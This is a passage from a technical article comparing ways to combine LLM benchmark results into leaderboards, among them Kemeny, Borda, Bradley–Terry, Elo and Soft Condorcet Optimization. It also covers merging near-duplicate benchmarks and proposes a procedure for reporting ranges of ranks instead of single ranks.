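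Merging the copies into one vote changes the consensus. Navasardyan and Davtyan did this for two pairs of benchmarks with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. They replaced each pair with its average and then ranked 51 models by average score, and 22 of the models moved by three places or more. GPT-4o rose nine places and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine, partly because pointing at objects had counted twice. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the merged ranking as the correct one, since what to merge is also a choice.

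A high correlation between two benchmarks is a weak reason to merge them when the models differ widely in ability, because any two good benchmarks will then agree on most pairs of models. Merging them would throw away independent evidence. Shared questions, a shared judge or a common source are better reasons. Shared departures from the consensus are too, such as when two benchmarks both rate the same model far higher than the other benchmarks do.

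An evaluator can also choose a smaller set of benchmarks that overlap less. Navasardyan and Davtyan add one benchmark at a time. At each step, they multiply a measure of how widely each remaining benchmark's scores spread the models by the share of variation in those scores that the benchmarks already chosen can't predict, then add the benchmark with the highest product. They selected four of the 12 benchmarks this way, which together had 78.5% of the total for all 12. Where2Place, a pointing test with the second-widest spread, was left out because the set already included another pointing test.

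A very noisy benchmark could be among the first this method selects, because random scores are also widely spread and impossible to predict. The paper acknowledges that noise can make a benchmark look unique.

A Bradley–Terry model was fitted to 4,231 comparisons, with each of the four benchmarks treated as a judge of every pair of models. Because these comparisons came from only four ballots, they carry much less information about the true order than 4,231 independent comparisons would.

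Procaccia and colleagues try to preserve the overall pattern of the votes instead. They require that, for every model and every position r, the share of chosen benchmarks that rank the model in the top r is within a tolerance ε of the share in the full collection. They prove that ln(2m)/ε² benchmarks are always enough for m models. For the 120 models and 141 benchmarks they take from BIG-bench, a tolerance of 0.2 gives a bound of 137 benchmarks, which is almost the full collection. In practice, their algorithm found sets with fewer benchmarks and a tighter tolerance than the official 24-benchmark version of BIG-bench.

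A set chosen this way reproduces the faults of the full collection. If a third of the benchmarks are near-copies of one test, about a third of the chosen set will favor the same models as that test. Procaccia and colleagues leave it to the user to make sure the full collection is suitable, so an evaluator should merge the near-copies before choosing the set.

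## Other ranking methods and what a leaderboard should report

The Kemeny rule is one way to combine results from the chosen benchmarks. Most leaderboards use a mean score or a Bradley–Terry model instead, and the choice of method can change which model ranks first.

### What each method uses and ignores

| Method | Uses | Assumes | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny order | The votes on each pair of models | Mallows noise, if the order is to be the most likely true one | Score gaps and the number of places between two models |
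| Mean score | The scores | A point has the same value on every test | How many tests each model wins |
| Borda count | Average position on the ballots | One place has the same value anywhere on a ballot | Score gaps and who beat whom |
| Bradley–Terry | Wins and losses in each pair | Each model has one strength, which sets its chance against every rival | Score gaps and majority cycles |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | The votes on each pair of models | A smooth curve is a good enough stand-in for the Kendall tau distance | Much the same as the Kemeny order |

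Soft Condorcet Optimization is the newest of these methods. The Kendall tau distance is hard to minimize because it jumps by one whenever two models swap places. As Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, the method gives each model a rating and replaces the jump with a smooth function of the ratings. A program can then reduce the disagreement by adjusting the ratings a little at a time. At the optimum, a model that beats every other by majority comes first, as it does in the Kemeny order.

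With complete ballots, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same order as the Borda count, even though it works with pairs, as the Kemeny rule does. The fitted strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If all models have met equally often, a model with more wins therefore has a higher strength, and the Borda count also ranks models by total wins. In Young's 13 votes, b has 16 wins, a has 14 and c has 9, so both methods put b first, while the Kemeny order starts with a.

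A developer could exploit this difference. Suppose five benchmarks rank A above B and four rank B above A, and B's developer adds B2, a slightly weaker copy that ranks directly below B on every benchmark. B now has 13 wins (four over A and nine over B2) and A has 10, so B ranks first under both Borda and Bradley–Terry. A stays first in the Kemeny order, which is A, B, B2, and the mean scores of A and B don't change.

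Bradley–Terry can also disagree with plain accuracy when the data are single questions. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* gives an example with three models and eight questions. Only X is right on three questions, only X and Y on another three, and only Y and Z on the other two, so X has six correct answers, Y five and Z two. Bradley–Terry leaves out a question when both models in a pair get the same result, so against Z, Y's record is 3–0 and X's is 6–2. Y's perfect record against Z puts it narrowly ahead of X, although X beats Y by 3 to 2. Repeating the eight questions a thousand times gives the same order, so more data doesn't help. The Kemeny order, with each question as a ballot, is X, Y, Z.

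Such reversals mostly affect close models. The same paper applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models on four sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. The other methods' orders had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the order by accuracy, so they reversed roughly 3% of the pairs.

### Simulated votes and Atari games

Lanctot and colleagues compared ranking methods by how quickly they learn the correct order. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method receives noisy scores for two AI agents on one task and updates its ranking. The error is the share of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds, so a method that reaches the correct order late still has a high error.

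For the simulated data, they drew a ranking of eight agents for each of 50 tasks from a Mallows model. On each task, they drew eight average scores between 0 and 100, assigned them to the agents in the order of that task's ranking, and added noise with a standard deviation of 20. For the real data, they used published results on 57 Atari video games for eight players, including a human expert, a program that plays at random and several trained agents. They rescaled each game's scores so that the worst player's average was 0 and the best player's was 100.

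| Method | Simulated tasks, φ = 0.3 | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| Elo, fitted to all results so far | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Kemeny-based sampling method | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The simulated tasks suit averaging because they all have the same scale. The differences are also small, since an error of 0.010 is about 0.3 pairs out of 28 and an error of 0.002 is about 0.06 pairs.

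The Kemeny-based method in the table has to estimate the votes from noisy scores as they arrive, which takes longer, so these results don't show that the Kemeny rule is worse at finding the true order from complete ballots. In Appendix B, Lanctot and colleagues gave the rule all 50 task rankings, and it found the true order in all 1,000 simulations at φ = 0.3. At φ = 0.6, the true order had the smallest total distance, alone or tied, in 822 of 1,000 simulations.

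On the Atari games, averaging disagreed with the reference order on about 7 of the 28 pairs. The rescaling may be partly responsible, because if one agent scores far above the rest on a game, the others end up close together near 0, and that game contributes almost nothing to the differences between them.

But nobody knows the true order of the Atari players, so Lanctot and colleagues measured error against the Kemeny order of the 57 games. They treated that order as the truth because it is the maximum-likelihood estimate under the Mallows model. Soft Condorcet Optimization minimizes a smooth version of the distance that the Kemeny order minimizes, so its low error shows that it approaches the Kemeny order quickly. The error of 0.260 shows only that averages and the Kemeny order disagree. Ghosh and colleagues had the reverse problem because they took average scores as the truth.

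The rankings also vary a lot between games. On 15 of the 57 games, the ranking was at distance 8 or more from the Kemeny order, out of a maximum of 28. Appendix B compares the spread of these distances with simulated ones in what it calls a "very rough depiction", but does not test whether the Mallows model fits. By direct calculation, the model would put about 1 game at distance 8 or more from the true order at φ = 0.3, 15 at φ = 0.53 and 23 at φ = 0.6.

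The count of 15 is therefore compatible with a Mallows model, though a much noisier one than φ = 0.3. At φ = 0.53, the Kemeny order of 57 independent games would match the true order exactly about 95% of the time. But the count is not evidence that the games share one true order, since the 15 outlying games could all reverse the same pairs.

Elo did reasonably well on both data sets, and Lanctot and colleagues call it a consistently reliable choice. But Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) report in *Ranking Unraveled* that Elo can rank language models inconsistently in head-to-head comparisons. This may be because the usual version updates the ratings after every match, so the result depends on the order of the matches. Fitting all matches at once, as in the table, avoids this dependence on order.

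### Models that judge each other

A human ranking is a more independent reference than the Kemeny order. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions and then rank all six anonymous answers, including their own. They combined the six ballots on each question with several voting rules and compared the results with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. These are the average correlations on a set of general questions written by GPT-4:

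| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |

Dodgson's rule ranks each model by the fewest ballot swaps it would need to beat every rival. It has a slightly higher Kendall correlation than the Kemeny rule but a lower Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to models that are many places off.

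Gao and colleagues conclude that the Kemeny rule is the most effective, but the evidence is weak. Its Kendall correlation of 0.362 means that about 68% of pairs match the human order, compared with about 67% for Borda, whose correlation is 0.348. The paper's average ranks imply that the set had only 48 questions, and the correlations varied widely between questions. The results are stronger evidence for combining the judges than for any particular way of combining them.

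They also built one ranking for each benchmark by averaging the models' positions in the Kemeny orders of its questions. This is a Borda count over Kemeny orders, so it doesn't test the Kemeny rule alone. These rankings had a Pearson correlation with human preferences of 0.941 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 0.907 on GPQA, compared with 0.319 and 0.311 for rankings by accuracy. They say the method beat accuracy on every benchmark, but accuracy did better on MMLU in their own figures, at 0.932 to 0.919. A high correlation also shows only that the judges' preferences match people's, and people may not prefer the correct answers.

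The experiment also shows how much one biased voter can affect a ranking. On the general questions, Claude 3 Opus gave itself an average rank of 3.2, while the other five judges gave it 4.1. Its rank in the Kemeny orders was about 4.2 with the models' self-votes and 4.1 without them, so its bias had almost no effect there. One GPT-4o version still gained about 0.3 places when self-votes were included.

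### Agreement between two halves of the voters

An evaluator can also compare rules without a reference order. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) randomly split the voters into two groups, apply each rule to both groups and count the pairs on which the two orders disagree. A tie counts as half a disagreement, because otherwise a rule that declared every pair tied would get a perfect score. After many random splits, they choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

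The ballots in the nine-benchmark example can be split into groups of four and five in only 126 ways, so the average disagreement between the two groups can be calculated exactly. Their rankings disagree on an average of 0.69 out of six pairs under the Kemeny rule and 1.21 under the Borda count.

The whole difference comes from C and D. The DBAC ballot puts D three places above C, and Borda counts that as three one-place wins, which almost cancels C's lead on the other eight ballots. Under Borda, the group that gets this ballot usually ranks D above C, and the other group ranks C above D. The Kemeny rule counts the ballot as a single vote for D over C, so the method of Berker and colleagues would choose Kemeny here.

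One test of the method used simulated ballots from 100 voters, who each ranked 10 of 100 items. When the ballots came from a Mallows model, the Kemeny rule was the most consistent and came closest to the true order. When they came from a Plackett–Luce model, the maximum-likelihood method for that model did best on both measures.

Real ballots gave a different result. Researchers who apply for time on the ALMA radio telescope rank ten of each other's proposals, and Berker and colleagues used the ballots from two rounds with more than 1,600 proposals each. The Kemeny rule was notably less consistent than Borda and Plackett–Luce. However, Berker and colleagues stopped the search for each Kemeny order after 15 minutes, so some of the inconsistency may come from unfinished searches. The search would finish for a leaderboard of thirty models.

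A ranking rule can be consistent and still give the wrong order. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes the models with the lowest Borda scores, was the most consistent of the 72 methods compared. Its order from a single attempt at each problem had a correlation of 0.892 with its order from all 80 attempts, on the four problem sets combined. Its correlation with the order by accuracy was only 0.807, compared with 0.865 for accuracy from a single attempt. Near-copies of a benchmark also make every rule look more consistent when they land in different groups, so an evaluator should keep them in the same group.

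### Ranges of ranks instead of single ranks

Any of these rules can return a complete order even if the data can't separate half of the models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) replaces each rank with a range called a confidence set.

One ranking method fits a Bradley–Terry model in which a model's strength can depend on features of the prompt. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference in strength between each pair of models, and widens the intervals so that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true differences. If a pair's interval excludes zero, one model is clearly above the other. With M models, a model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly above it, and its worst is M minus the number clearly below it. In a list of ten, a model with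 two others clearly above it and three clearly below could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

They applied this to human votes from Arena on ten models and ten kinds of prompt. Only two of the 100 resulting ranges contain a single rank: Grok-4 was first on prompts with specific requirements, and Amazon Nova Pro was last on creative ones. For problem-solving prompts, eight of the ten models could be first. The data did support some weaker claims. On coding prompts, for example, Qwen-Max and ChatGPT-4o were both in the top four, and Nova Pro was ninth or tenth.

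A second data set, which covers five older models and uses prompt length as the only feature, shows how the ranges depend on the amount of relevant evidence. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-4-1106 was first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last, with the other two tied for third. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, every model could hold any rank. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that length has a steady effect on strength, so uncertainty about that effect grows with prompt length.

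These ranges are too narrow if the votes depend on each other. Avelar Menendez and colleagues treat each turn of a conversation as a separate comparison, although one person usually judges all the turns. They also drop tied votes, which are evidence that two models are close.

### A procedure for reporting an order

A leaderboard can apply the same idea to benchmarks. It should place one model above another only if that order survives a new draw of benchmarks, the loss of any one of them and a change of ranking rule. The steps are:

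1. Group the voters into families that share questions, a judge or another source, and compute the Kemeny order. A voter that shares nothing with the others is its own family.
2. Resample whole families at least 1,000 times, recompute the order each time and record how often each pair keeps its order.
3. Remove each family in turn and recompute the order.
4. Recompute the order with a rule that uses different information, such as the Borda count, or the mean score if all the tests share a scale.

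If a pair fails any of these checks, the leaderboard should show it as a tie. Counting the models clearly above and below each model then gives that model's range of ranks.

With nine independent benchmarks, a 7–2 majority would pass a 95% cutoff for the resampling in step 2, because it survives in 97% of the draws. But two equally good models split nine votes 7–2 or more unevenly 18% of the time. A 99% cutoff requires at least 8–1, which equal models reach only 4% of the time. Avelar Menendez and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that ranges made directly from resampled ranks can miss the true rank more often than they should. The resampling therefore only filters out weak claims.

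The table applies the procedure to the nine-benchmark example with the 99% cutoff, first treating all nine benchmarks as independent and then treating the four ABCD benchmarks as one family of near-copies.

| Model | Kemeny rank | Range if all nine are independent | Range if four are near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| C | 3 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| D | 4 | 3–4 | 1–4 |

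With nine independent benchmarks, A and B are clearly above C and D, because those majorities are 8–1 or 9–0. The majorities within the two pairs are 6–3 and hold in only 86% of the draws. So the leaderboard would show A and B as tied, even though the Mallows model gives odds of 48 to 1 that A is better than B.

Grouping the near-copies into one family leaves only six families, one of which ranks D first. A stays above D in 97% of the draws, which is below the cutoff, so D could have any rank. Only the orderings of A above C and B above C meet the cutoff, and all six families agree on both. Removing the family of near-copies would also reverse the order of A and B, from 6–3 for A to 3–2 for B.

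Removing a family rarely rejects a pair that has passed the resampling, because about a third of the draws already omit any given family. But it does identify the family an order depends on. Readers should know if that family is a single judge from the same developer as the winner. Changing the ranking rule matters most when models are close and some ballots place them far apart, so a leaderboard should show a and b in Young's example as tied.

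Six families is a sensible minimum for claiming any order. A pair on which three families agree passes every check, but three families would also rank two equal models the same way a quarter of the time. With six families, the chance is 3%. Longer lists of models also contain more accidental passes. If ten models were equally good and nine independent benchmarks ranked them, on average about 1.8 of the 45 pairs would still have a majority of 8–1 or 9–0. To limit the chance of even one false claim, as the joint intervals of Avelar Menendez and colleagues do, an evaluator needs a stricter cutoff and more benchmarks.

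The leaderboard should publish the ballots, the families and the setup for each test alongside the ranges, so that others can regroup the benchmarks and repeat the checks. Likelihood ratios can go in a separate column, with the φ used to compute them and the effective number of voters. If the leaderboard has separate orders by domain, each order needs its own ranges, and the leaderboard should show scores without a ranking for any domain with fewer than six families.
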